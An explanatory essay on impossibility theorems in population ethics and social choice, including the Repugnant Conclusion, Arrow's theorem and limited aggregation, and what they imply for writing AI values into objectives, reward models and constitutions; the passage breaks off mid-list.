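# Must any complete formal specification of values endorse some repugnant verdicts?

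## What is a complete formal specification of values?

A complete formal specification of values is a rule that determines, for any two possible outcomes, which is better or whether they are equally good. It can be a formula, a ranking or a scoring program. Since 1950, economists and philosophers have proved a series of theorems about such rules. According to each theorem, no rule can satisfy every principle on a short list of principles about good outcomes, though each principle is hard to deny on its own. Many of these results belong to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people ever live. AI researchers are now interested in them too, because developers have begun to write values down or train them into machines. The theorems raise the question of whether anyone who specifies values completely must accept some verdicts that most people,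 after careful thought, find repugnant.

### A cycle of three options

Suppose exactly one of three worlds will exist. The levels in the table measure how good a whole life is for the person living it. A life at level 0 is neither good nor bad for that person, a life at 100 is excellent, and a life at 1 or 2 is barely worth living.

| Option | Who lives, and how well | Total welfare | Average welfare |
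|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at level 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| B | The same million at 100, plus 999 million others at level 1 | 1,099 million | about 1.1 |
| C | 1 billion people, all at level 2 | 2,000 million | 2 |

Three principles bear on the choice. Greaves states the first two in *Population axiology*. Under the Mere Addition Principle, adding people whose lives are worth living does not make a world worse if it leaves no one else worse off, so B is not worse than A. Under Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, a world with perfect equality and more total welfare is better than another world with the same number of people but less welfare and unequal lives, so C is better than B. The third principle is the thought that even a very large population with barely tolerable lives is not better than a world of excellent ones, so C is not better than A.

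A complete ranking of the three leaves no pair unranked, so "not worse than" amounts to "at least as good as". A is then at least as good as C, and C is better than B, so A is better than B. But the principles also require B to be at least as good as A. Since a ranking cannot be circular, no complete ranking can satisfy all the principles.

Leaving ties aside, there are only six ways to rank three options. The order C, B, A breaks only the third principle, A, C, B breaks only Mere Addition, and B, A, C breaks only Non-Anti-Egalitarianism. Each of the remaining orders breaks two principles. A planner who adds up welfare gets C, B, A, and one who averages it gets A, C, B, so both have a consistent ranking that breaks one principle.

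The verdict that C is better than A is an instance of what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. This result depends little on the particular figures in the table. Adding more than 98 million people at level 1 to A always brings the average below 2, so an equal world of the same size at level 2 has a larger total. The same construction works for a starting population of any size, however good its lives are. Anyone who ranks completely and keeps the first two principles in every case must therefore accept the Repugnant Conclusion in full.

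### Outcomes, lives and orderings

These arguments deliberately describe outcomes in little detail. For Pivato, in *Rank additive Population Axiology*, a social outcome specifies which people exist and the lifetime utility of each. Greaves adds that it covers the whole history of the universe, and that nearly all writers on the subject hold every other value fixed, such as whether people get what they deserve. This is why most of the principles include the phrase "other things being equal". A reader can find the cycle troubling without believing that welfare is all that matters.

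A welfare level need not be a number. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, defines it by comparing lives: two lives have the same welfare if each has at least as high welfare as the other, and a level is the class of all lives with the same welfare. A positive level lies above a neutral life, and a negative level lies below it. The table above assumes more, since Non-Anti-Egalitarianism refers to total welfare, which requires adding welfare across lives. Arrhenius states conditions that don't use sums, so refusing to measure lives in units does not by itself remove the problem.

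An ordering compares outcomes by the relation "at least as good as". It is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. It is complete if, for any two outcomes, at least one is at least as good as the other. A partial ordering is also transitive but leaves some pairs incomparable, which means that neither outcome is better and the two are not equally good. Allowing incomparable pairs is one proposed remedy for the cycle.

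Completeness is relative to a range of outcomes. A bank's rule for ranking loan applications may be complete over those applications without ranking A, B or C. The theorems of population ethics need a rich range of outcomes. Arrhenius assumes that for every number of people and every welfare level, there is a possible population of that many people at that level.

A population axiology is an ordering of populations, including populations of different sizes. An adequacy condition is a principle that any acceptable ordering is supposed to satisfy, and an impossibility theorem is a proof that no ordering satisfies all the conditions on a list. Many of these proofs work like the example above. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley 2019) describes them as chains of worlds in which each condition fixes one comparison and the last comparison leads back to the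 first world. Arrhenius's theorem, which rules out any population axiology that meets five conditions at once, does not assume that the ordering is complete.

### From an ordering to a number

Programmers usually want to express values as numbers. A utility function u does this by assigning a real number to each outcome so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. Every such function yields a complete ordering, because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, and "larger than" is never circular. The ordering determines only the relative order of the numbers, so doubling or cubing them all leaves the ranking unchanged.

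Constructing a utility function from an ordering takes more care than the reverse. If one can list the outcomes as first, second, third and so on, even without end, every complete ordering of them has a utility function. One can construct it by going through the list and giving each outcome a number that ranks it correctly against the outcomes already numbered. Such a number always exists because there is another number between any two.

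A complete ordering of a continuum of outcomes may have no numerical representation. The standard example is lexical priority, where no amount of one value makes up for any loss of another. Suppose each outcome has a degree of safety s and a degree of comfort w, which can be any real numbers. The safer outcome is always better, and comfort only breaks ties. This ordering is complete. Now suppose some function u represented it, giving better outcomes higher numbers. For every value of s, the outcome (s, 1) is better than (s, 0), so there is an interval between u(s, 0) and u(s, 1). Intervals for different values of s cannot overlap, because safer outcomes always score higher. Every interval contains a fraction, so each value of s would have a different fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such u exists.

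A pair of numbers does the job instead, compared the way a dictionary compares words, first entry first. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose lexical utilities of this sort for AI systems, with an instruction to shut down ranked above whatever task the system is doing. The proposal gives up the single number and can still rank every pair of options, so a lexical ranking is as exposed to the three-option cycle as a sum is. (On a computer even the single number comes back. With finite precision there are only finitely many pairs, and they all fit on one scale if the steps in safety are wide enough.)

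### Ranking outcomes and choosing actions

Greaves distinguishes an axiology, which ranks states of affairs as better or worse, from a theory of what people ought to do. Someone may think that killing one person to save two would bring about the better outcome and still hold that it is wrong. A choice rule picks out the permissible actions from those available. The same ranking can be combined with different choice rules, such as "do whatever has the best outcome", "never lie, and otherwise do what is best", or "do anything good enough".

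Actions also differ from outcomes in that their results are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues follow the usual treatment in decision theory, in which an act is a mapping from states of the world to outcomes. In their example, a shop can refund a customer at once, refuse, or ask for the product back. The outcome of each act depends on whether the product is faulty and whether the customer is telling the truth. The usual way to rank acts is by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of the state that produces it.

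Ranking gambles by expected utility requires more of u than an ordering of outcomes. A certain utility of 1 ranks above an even chance of 1.5 or 0, which has an expected utility of 0.75. Cubing the utilities preserves the ranking of outcomes, but the gamble's expected utility becomes about 1.7, so it now ranks above the certain outcome, which stays at 1. Two specifications can therefore rank every pair of outcomes the same way and still prescribe different choices.

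Greaves argues that the theorems are a problem even for people who don't derive duties from good outcomes, because every plausible moral theory needs some view of which outcomes are better, and because some versions of the theorems are about what one ought to choose. *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* likewise argues that the paradoxes arise for theories that give rules of conduct without ranking outcomes.

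### Three ways of writing values into AI

Developers specify values mainly through an explicit objective, a reward model or a constitution. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) treats all three as attempts to express human values as a fixed formal object. They differ a good deal in how complete they are.

An explicit objective is a formula that somebody has chosen. Eckersley gives two examples from public administration. Britain's National Health Service counts years of life gained or lost, weighted by their quality, and the US Environmental Protection Agency prices risks to life by what people will pay to avoid similar risks. Each formula produces a number, so it gives a complete ordering of everything it can score.

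A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's answers. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes the standard approach, in which developers fit the reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers and then train the AI system to score well on it. The usual fitting method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that each answer y to a prompt has a hidden score r(y), and that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))). The probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer therefore increases with the difference in score.

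The result is a complete ordering of the answers to a given prompt, whether or not the people who compared them had one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that human preferences form cycles when different features of the answers decide different comparisons. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test: scores can reproduce the votes only if the log odds around every cycle sum to zero. Suppose 73 per cent of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, 73 per cent prefer 2 to 3, and 73 per cent prefer 3 to 1. Each comparison has log odds of about 1, so the sum is about 3 and no scores fit. Practitioners fit the model anyway, and with these votes it would give all three answers the same score, even though a majority preferred one answer in every pair. Benavoli and colleagues point out that completeness is also imposed when preferences are collected, because annotators usually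 have to pick one answer even when they find the two incomparable.

Still, the reward model ranks answers, whereas A, B and C are worlds. Ranking answers does not imply that anyone has ranked the worlds those answers might help to bring about.

A constitution is a written document of principles and rules that a developer trains an AI system to follow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one with levels of authority for settling conflicts between instructions, a small set of hard rules, a larger set of defaults, and guidance for grey areas that is not meant to be "a single mechanical rule". Benefiting humanity is a goal for OpenAI as a company, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. The new version, which OpenAI announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the guidance around five values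 and relies on good judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) consists mostly of factors and priorities to weigh in each case, along with a few things the model should never do. None of these documents gives a complete ordering of outcomes.

Spizzirri objects that such documents only postpone the problem. "Be helpful and harmless" doesn't settle what a system should do when the two goals conflict, and the system still has to do something. That seems right, but acting in every case doesn't require a complete ordering of outcomes. A model can ask its user, decline, or pick at random without ranking one outcome above the other.

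### The two steps in the question

The question "Must any complete formal specification of values endorse some repugnant verdicts?" combines a logical claim with a moral one. The logical claim is that some condition on a given list must fail. A valid proof establishes this for every ordering the theorem covers, regardless of how anyone feels about it. The proof for A, B and C took a few lines.

The moral claim is that the failure is repugnant. The theorem implies that some condition fails but not which one, so a "yes" answer requires showing that giving up any one of the conditions is repugnant. The argument fails if even one of them can be given up with tolerable results.

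Some of the three principles in the example are easier to give up than others. Greaves reports that many people are willing, on reflection, to drop Mere Addition, while violating Non-Anti-Egalitarianism seems unacceptable. Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, accept the Repugnant Conclusion and attribute its repugnance to bias in untutored intuition. If they are right, this offers a broad escape from the theorems in Greaves's survey, because each has a condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion or a close relative. Greaves thinks choosing a population axiology comes down to "which intuition one is least unwilling to give up".

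Arrhenius answers defenders of the Repugnant Conclusion with a weaker condition, which excludes only the Very Repugnant Conclusion. That conclusion ranks a huge population, made up of lives barely worth living and any number of terrible lives, above a population of excellent lives. Someone can accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one, for instance by giving suffering more weight than happiness, so a theorem that uses the weaker condition is harder to dismiss. It is still possible to reject the condition by accepting the Very Repugnant Conclusion as well.

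Eckersley worries instead that it would be irresponsible at present to build the rejection of any one of these principles into a machine that makes high-stakes decisions, because there is so much uncertainty and no political consensus about them. That could hold even if Tännsjö and Huemer are right about the Repugnant Conclusion, since a developer can be wrong to impose even a true verdict on people who reject it.

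## Does a fixed group of people already force a hard choice?

The cycle of A, B and C depended on comparing worlds with different numbers of people. But even if the same people will exist whatever anyone chooses, theorems limit how a ranking can combine their preferences, and how it can weigh a great harm to one person against small harms to many. Developers might try to derive a ranking from people's own preferences to avoid imposing contested values on them, and the limits on combining preferences would constrain any such ranking.

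### Majorities that go in a circle

Three people vote on three policies, X, Y and Z. The first ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority does not. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure could do better, and he started from the properties that a good procedure should have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his five conditions in their modern form:

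- **Unrestricted Domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social Ordering:** the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- **Non-Dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences society always shares.
- **Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives:** how society ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

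Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five if there are more than two options. One standard proof uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if society ranks one option above another whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else thinks. By Weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive. The proof then shows that smaller and smaller groups are decisive, until only one person is left.

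The first step is to show that a group that wins on one pair of options wins on every pair. Suppose society ranks X above Y when the group prefers X and everyone else prefers Y. Now let the group's members rank the options in the order X, Y, Z, while everyone else puts Y above both X and Z. Society ranks X above Y because the group wins on that pair, and Y above Z because everybody does, so it must rank X above Z. This holds however the others rank X against Z, so by Independence the group always wins on X against Z. Similar arguments extend this to every other pair.

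The second step splits a decisive group into two parts and uses Condorcet's pattern. The first part ranks the options X, Y, Z, the second ranks them Y, Z, X, and everyone outside the group ranks them Z, X, Y. Both parts prefer Y to Z, so society does too. If society ranks Y above X, it agrees with the second part against everyone else. If it does not, it ranks X at least as high as Y and therefore above Z, which agrees with the first part against everyone else. Either way, one of the smaller parts determines society's ranking of one pair against everyone else's preference, so by the first step that part is decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive person, a dictator.

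Weakening the conditions slightly doesn't help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard studied procedures that keep strict preference transitive but let ties be intransitive. He found that each creates an oligarchy, a group whose members get their way when they agree and can each veto any strict ranking they oppose. Restricting the domain is more promising where people's preferences are known to be similar, but Arrow knew that his result requires much less variety in preferences than Unrestricted Domain allows.

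Still, Arrow's theorem applies to procedures for turning people's preferences into a ranking, not to a single ranking. Writing down a complete ranking of X, Y and Z does not make anyone a dictator, because the conditions restrict how the ranking would change if people's preferences were different. The theorem is therefore a problem for a specification such as "do whatever people collectively prefer" if it relies only on how each person ranks the options.

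### Liberty against unanimity

Amartya Sen, another economist, found a conflict in 1970 that arises even without assuming Independence. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and either a prude reads it, a lewd man reads it, or nobody does. The prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man's first choice is that the prude reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody reads it.

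A liberal might hold that each man's own reading is his own business. The prude's preference should then decide between his reading the book and nobody reading it, so nobody reading it is better. Likewise, the lewd man's preference makes his reading it better than nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so by Weak Pareto the prude reading it is better. These three verdicts form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general result that Unrestricted Domain and Weak Pareto conflict with giving each person a private sphere in which their own preferences prevail.

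Knowing how strongly the two men feel would make no difference, because the direction of their preferences already settles all three comparisons. The philosopher Robert Nozick replied that rights limit what people may do to each other and do not rank outcomes. On this view, each man decides whether he himself reads the book. The lewd man reads it, although both would have preferred the prude to read it instead. This disregards a unanimous preference, but few people would find that repugnant, because the preference rests on what each man wants the other to read.

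### Comparing strengths of preference

Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. If such comparisons do make sense, his result no longer applies. Suppose the three voters score the policies on a common scale:

| Voter | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Third | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 19 | 12 |

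The voters rank the policies as in Condorcet's example, but the total scores put Y first, X second and Z last. Y beats X although two of the three voters prefer X, because they prefer it by only 1 point and 8 points, while the third prefers Y by 10. Totals can't form a cycle, and the comparison between any two policies depends only on the scores for those two. So adding scores satisfies all five conditions once the procedure is allowed to use them.

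The scores must share a common scale. If nobody can say how one voter's points compare with another's, tripling the first voter's scores would only change the units, yet it would put X ahead of Y, by 38 to 37. Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility remains even when each person's utility is measured, if utilities can't be compared between people. With comparisons, a planner can escape it in more than one way, such as by adding the scores or by following the maximin rule, which chooses the option whose worst-off person is best off.

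### Harsanyi's argument for adding

John Harsanyi argued for adding in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present his aggregation theorem with two premises. First, each person's good and the overall good both obey expected utility theory, so that both rankings of gambles are complete and transitive and meet two further axioms. By one of these, Independence (a different principle from Arrow's), mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others never changes which is better. By the other, Continuity, small enough changes in probability never reverse a strict ranking. The second premise is Ex-Ante Pareto: a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that the overall ranking of prospects has the form

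W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is person i's expected utility and wᵢ is a positive weight.

Their proof uses fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and coconuts are the worst fruit for both. Under one plan, a fair coin decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. Under another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like, and the other gets a coconut. Each person has the same even chance under both plans, so by Ex-Ante Pareto the plans are equally good. If V is the overall utility, and V is 0 when both get coconuts, then

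V(apple, strawberry) = V(apple, coconut) + V(coconut, strawberry).

In each case on the right, one person is at the bottom of the scale. The overall ranking then follows the other person's good, so V equals that person's utility times a fixed weight. Adding the two weighted utilities gives the formula.

Ann and Bob always fare equally well under the first plan, whereas the second plan always leaves one of them better off than the other. Anyone who thinks this makes the first plan better has to reject a premise. Some critics accept the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but not for gambles. Others, following Peter Diamond, reject Independence because tossing a coin for a good that can't be shared seems fairer than giving it to Ann outright.

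Rejecting a premise also has bad consequences. Suppose one plan gives two people a utility of 4 each, and another tosses a coin to decide which of them gets 10 and which gets 0. Each expects 5 from the gamble, so both prefer it. A planner who cares enough about equality will choose the first plan against the wishes of everyone affected. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this point to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. According to the post, adding a term for equality to such an AI's objective risks choices that humanity unanimously opposes. A commenter on the post imagines one person who wants the universe turned into paperclips and another who wants staples. A fair bargain between them might be a coin toss that is better than either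 certain result, but no expected utility ranking can put a gamble above all its possible outcomes.

Sen raised a different objection, that Harsanyi's utilities need not measure welfare. He considered the theorems hardly relevant to social ethics (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2018). Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their welfare. Two people with welfare of 5 each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have a total of only about 3.2, so the theorem's sum is higher when welfare is equal. This is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. But as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, under the theorem, priority for the worse off comes with caution about risk. On the same square-root scale, a moderate level of welfare for certain is better for a person than an even chance of double or nothing. Anyone who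 considers that gamble equally good must add up welfare itself, and then its distribution makes no difference.

Nozick's utility monster, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), turns this into a repugnant verdict. The monster gets 100 units of welfare from an apple that would give anyone else 1. To maximise total welfare, a planner must give it every apple, however hungry everyone else is. With the square-root scale and a hundred ordinary people, the monster would get half the apples, which is less extreme but still troubling. Another proposal, from the discussion of the forum post, is to multiply the monster's utility by a small weight. This would violate impartiality, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. That principle requires everyone's utility to be on the same scale. Derek Parfit thought the example misleading because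 nobody can imagine a life with millions of times the welfare of a very well-off person. His objection is a reason to distrust our intuition about the case, but the formula still implies the same verdict.

### From torture to headaches

One can reach a similar verdict with a fixed population. Suppose there are 10²⁰ people, about 12 billion times as many as now live on earth. In the first outcome, one person is tortured for a year. In the second, ten people suffer slightly less severe pain for a year. Each further step makes the pain a little milder and multiplies the number of sufferers by ten. In every outcome, everyone else is free of pain. After 20 steps, all 10²⁰ people have a mild headache.

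At each step it seems worse for ten times as many people to suffer almost as much. If all 20 judgments are right and "worse than" is transitive, the last outcome is worse than the first, so it would be better to let one person suffer a year of torture than to let everyone have a headache. The argument requires no utilities or weights, and the ranking doesn't have to be complete, because only the compared pairs matter. Similar arguments use gambles, where each step slightly lowers the probability of winning but offers a much larger prize.

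Anyone who adds up harms reaches this verdict. If the torture is a trillion times as bad as a headache, then more than a trillion headaches are worse than the torture. Giving extra weight to the worst off raises the number of headaches needed but doesn't change the verdict. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, points out that enough headaches still outweigh a death on standard versions of prioritarianism and of egalitarian views that also value everyone's welfare.

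Some philosophers accept this conclusion. Alastair Norcross, who introduced the comparison between headaches and lives, argued that people already accept such trade-offs, for instance when they choose convenient speed limits over lower ones that would save lives. John Broome and Michael Huemer argue that the contrary intuitions are unreliable. Nobody can picture 10²⁰ headaches, so we may react as if there were only a few thousand. The speed limit example is weaker evidence than it seems, because each driver accepts a small risk in return for a benefit, whereas the torture victim gets nothing.

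One could instead reject one of the 20 judgments. If no number of headaches can outweigh the torture, a complete and transitive ranking must contain a step at which no number of people with the milder pain can outweigh some group with the slightly worse one. Otherwise, one could add enough people at each step until the headaches outweighed the torture. Making the steps smaller brings the two pains closer together but doesn't remove that step. *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (Mann 2022) describes the result as a view on which claims fall into separate categories, and no number of lower claims outweighs the higher ones even if the two kinds are nearly indistinguishable. Such a ranking can be complete, but it needs lexical priority at a boundary that nobody knows how to justify.

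A third group, including Larry Temkin, keeps all the pairwise judgments and takes seriously the idea that "worse than" is not transitive. This means giving up an ordering.

### Two tyrannies

Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden formalized the conflict as a theorem in 2010. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, restates it as the impossibility of satisfying five conditions with a transitive ranking of outcomes, even one that leaves some pairs unranked. Two of the conditions limit trade-offs in opposite directions. Minimal aggregation requires that, for at least one population size, a small enough loss to one person is acceptable if everyone else gains enough. Minimal non-aggregation requires that a large gain to the worst-off person, if that person is poor enough, justifies a small loss to each of the best-off people, however many there are. The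 other three conditions are that an outcome is better if everyone is better off in it (Weak Pareto), that shifting welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their positions makes things no worse (Pigou–Dalton transfer), and that copying every person the same number of times does not change how two outcomes rank (replication invariance).

The proof can be illustrated with one poor person at level 10 and ten rich people at level 100. Suppose it is acceptable for the poor person to lose 1 if each rich person gains 5, and for every rich person to lose 1 if the worst-off person gains 10. The next step is to make a hundred copies of everyone.

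| Outcome | 100 poor people | 1,000 rich people |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 each | 100 each |
| Each poor person loses 1, each rich person gains 5 | 9 each | 105 each |
| One poor person gains 10, each rich person loses 1 | One at 19, the rest at 9 | 104 each |
| The poor share the gain equally | 9.1 each | 104 each |
| The last two changes happen five more times | 9.6 each | 99 each |

The conditions imply that each outcome is at least as good as the one above it. Aggregation and replication invariance justify the first change, non-aggregation the second, Pigou–Dalton transfer the third, and repetition the last. Transitivity then implies that the final outcome is at least as good as the first. But everyone is worse off in the final outcome, so Weak Pareto implies that it is worse. Different figures may require more copies or more rounds, but they lead to the same contradiction.

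Fleurbaey and Tungodden showed that a ranking that drops aggregation but keeps the other conditions must be a version of maximin. It must then favour a tiny gain for the worst-off person over any loss to everyone else, so long as that person remains the worst off. They called this the tyranny of non-aggregation. Maximin also has its own version of the utility monster, a miserable being that gains almost nothing from any resource and therefore receives all of them. A ranking that drops non-aggregation must allow some cases in which small benefits to enough well-off people outweigh a serious loss to someone badly off, which they called the tyranny of aggregation.

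Dropping replication invariance avoids both tyrannies in their pure form. One ranking that does this is the geometric Gini ordering. It ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. If the fraction is half, the weights are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and everyone above the worst-off person together counts for less than that person alone. The relative weight of the poor and the rich also changes with the size of the population. With one poor and one rich person, the poor person counts twice as much, but with two of each, the poor together count four times as much as the rich. Sakamoto objects that such rankings protect minorities too much and neglect everyone else.

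Sakamoto also shows that the conflict worsens if aggregation has to apply more widely. If some fixed number of people, say a thousand, is always enough for their large gains to justify one person's small loss, aggregation and non-aggregation conflict given only Weak Pareto and transitivity. If the number required is instead a fixed proportion of the population, the two principles and equal treatment of persons can all hold together. Replication invariance must still be given up, at least if the ranking also satisfies Pigou–Dalton transfer. Complete rankings between the two tyrannies are therefore possible, but they make the importance of a person's loss depend on how many other people there are.

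### Counting only comparable claims

Many philosophers want the number of people affected to count in some cases and not others. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, traces the most influential version of this view to Thomas Scanlon and Frances Kamm. On this version, it is right to save enough people from paralysis and let one person die, but wrong to let someone die to spare others a mild headache, however many they are. This is because only paralysis is serious enough to be weighed against death.

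Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, makes this into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Each person who stands to gain has a claim, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The rule is to satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

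To decide whether a claim is strong enough, Voorhoeve asks whether a person could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's life. Someone may use their own resources to prevent their own paraplegia, even if the same resources could save a stranger's life, but they may not do so to prevent a headache. He also cites an online survey of 532 people. In it, 64 per cent gave the answers his rule implies, that enough paraplegias should take priority over one life but no number of headaches should. Another 31 per cent would save the one life in both cases, and 4 per cent thought that enough headaches, like enough paraplegias, should take priority. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve does not treat them as representative. Even so, very few of them accepted the verdict on headaches that follows from adding up welfare, though they were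 likely to know the arguments for it.

The rule can produce a cycle when there are three options. Mann imagines a choice between saving one person from death, 100 people from serious injury, and a million people from headaches. Injuries are relevant to death and headaches are relevant to injuries, but headaches are not relevant to death. Suppose that 100 injuries outweigh a death, and a thousand headaches outweigh an injury. In pairwise comparisons, the rule then ranks preventing the injuries above preventing the death, preventing the headaches above preventing the injuries, and preventing the death above preventing the headaches.

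Voorhoeve breaks the cycle by comparing each claim with the strongest competing claim in the whole set of options. When saving the dying person is an option, the headaches don't count, and the right choice is to prevent the injuries. If that person can no longer be saved, the headaches count again and the right choice is to prevent them. So whether injuries or headaches take priority depends on a third option that nobody will choose in either case.

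Critics including Norcross and Parfit find this perplexing. A doctor who follows the rule would have to find out whether the dying patient could be saved, knowing that she won't save him whatever the answer is. Voorhoeve replies that this pattern is familiar from promises. Suppose you may keep your spare room empty, although letting an asylum seeker use it would be admirable. If you have promised the room to a friend, you may no longer keep it empty, but you may still break your promise and take in the asylum seeker. You need to know whether you made the promise, even if you aren't going to keep it. In *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, Privitera (2017) nevertheless argues that Voorhoeve does not solve the problems that the cycle creates.

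Defenders also deny that the rule is inconsistent. They argue that curing headaches while someone is left to die is a different option from curing headaches when nobody is dying. That is a reasonable way to describe choices, but it means the rule doesn't give a fixed ranking of injuries against headaches. Tomlin notes that a cycle is less troubling in a theory of whom to save than in a theory of which outcomes are better, since "ought to be chosen over" need not be transitive. A complete ranking of outcomes, however, cannot contain the cycle. A specification could include the available alternatives in its description of each outcome, but it would then have to cover every set of options in which the outcome might occur.

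The promise analogy also doesn't cover every case. In another of Mann's examples, a rescuer can save one person from death, 1,000 people from serious injury, or 999 people from serious injury and a million others from headaches. The third option beats each of the others in a direct comparison. Voorhoeve's rule selects the second option, because the headaches are irrelevant when the rescuer could save the dying person instead. Mann finds it more natural to ignore the headaches when comparing them with the death, but to count them when choosing between the second and third options.

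Even a choice between two groups can cause trouble if the people in them have different claims. In a case of Tomlin's, one group contains a dying person and the other contains ten people facing severe impairment. Suppose the dying person's claim has strength 95 and each severe impairment claim has strength 10, so the second group wins by 100 to 95. Now add ten people facing mild impairment to each group, each with a claim of strength 1.1. Mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death. If a claim counts only when it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim in the opposing group, the ten new people count on the dying person's side but not on the other. The second group then loses by 100 to 106, although both groups gained the same claims. Measuring every claim against the strongest one overall would prevent this reversal, but then a person facing mild impairment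 would count for nothing against people facing severe impairment, merely because someone on the same side is dying.

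## Why does every ranking of populations break some plausible principle?

Comparing people's welfare on a common scale is enough to escape Arrow's theorem, but it doesn't help when the number of people varies. Arrhenius points out that his population theorem holds even for a planner who has all the information about welfare anyone could want. His theorem grew out of a simpler argument of Parfit's, which uses only two kinds of change to a population.

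### From A to Z

Parfit's mere addition paradox compares three worlds. In world A, a million people live at level 100. World A+ contains the same million people, still at level 100, and another million at level 50. A+ only adds good lives, so the Mere Addition Principle implies that A+ is not worse than A. In world B, all two million people live at level 80. Non-Anti-Egalitarianism implies that B is better than A+, because B has more total welfare and no inequality. A complete ranking that satisfies both principles must therefore put B above A, yet many people who compare the two directly think B is worse.

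The same two changes can be applied to B, so accepting the result because life in B is still good does not end the argument. We add two million people at level 40, then move everyone to level 64. Each round doubles the population and lowers the shared welfare level by a fifth.

| World | People | Welfare level | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | 2 million | Half at 100, half at 50 | 150 million |
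| B | 2 million | 80 | 160 million |
| After 10 rounds | About 1 billion | About 11 | About 11 billion |
| Z, after 20 rounds | About 1 trillion | About 1.2 | About 1.2 trillion |

Each round ends in a better world than it began with, so Z is better than A. This is the Repugnant Conclusion.

The earlier cycle of three options reached Z in one jump, by adding 999 million people at level 1 to a million at level 100. Parfit came to doubt that kind of addition. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, reports Parfit's view that most people find it easy to believe that adding people whose lives are only just worth living makes things worse. The slow route to Z is harder to resist on these grounds, because the people added in each round have half the welfare of everyone else. To stop it, one must say in which round adding people with good lives became bad.

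One can also reach the Repugnant Conclusion without mere addition. Thomas's proof in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* uses Dominance Addition, the principle that a population gets no worse if everyone in it becomes better off and some people with good lives join them. Suppose a million people at level 100 rise to 101, and a vast number of people join them at level 1. Everyone then moves to level 2, which is no worse if the newcomers are numerous enough, and finally to level 3. The last world is better than the first. *In Defence of Repugnance* uses a similar argument, the "Benign Addition Proof", to defend accepting the conclusion.

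Dominance Addition has little force against anyone who has already rejected Mere Addition, though it sounds safer because everyone who already exists gains. People who think it is bad to add lives barely worth living can reply that adding a vast number of them is bad enough to outweigh a one-point gain for a million people.

### Five conditions

Arrhenius wanted conditions that are harder to reject than either of these principles. His sixth theorem, the one he considers strongest, says that no population axiology satisfies all of the following. In plain words, where levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living, 100 is excellent, −97 is terrible and a difference of one point is slight, the conditions are:

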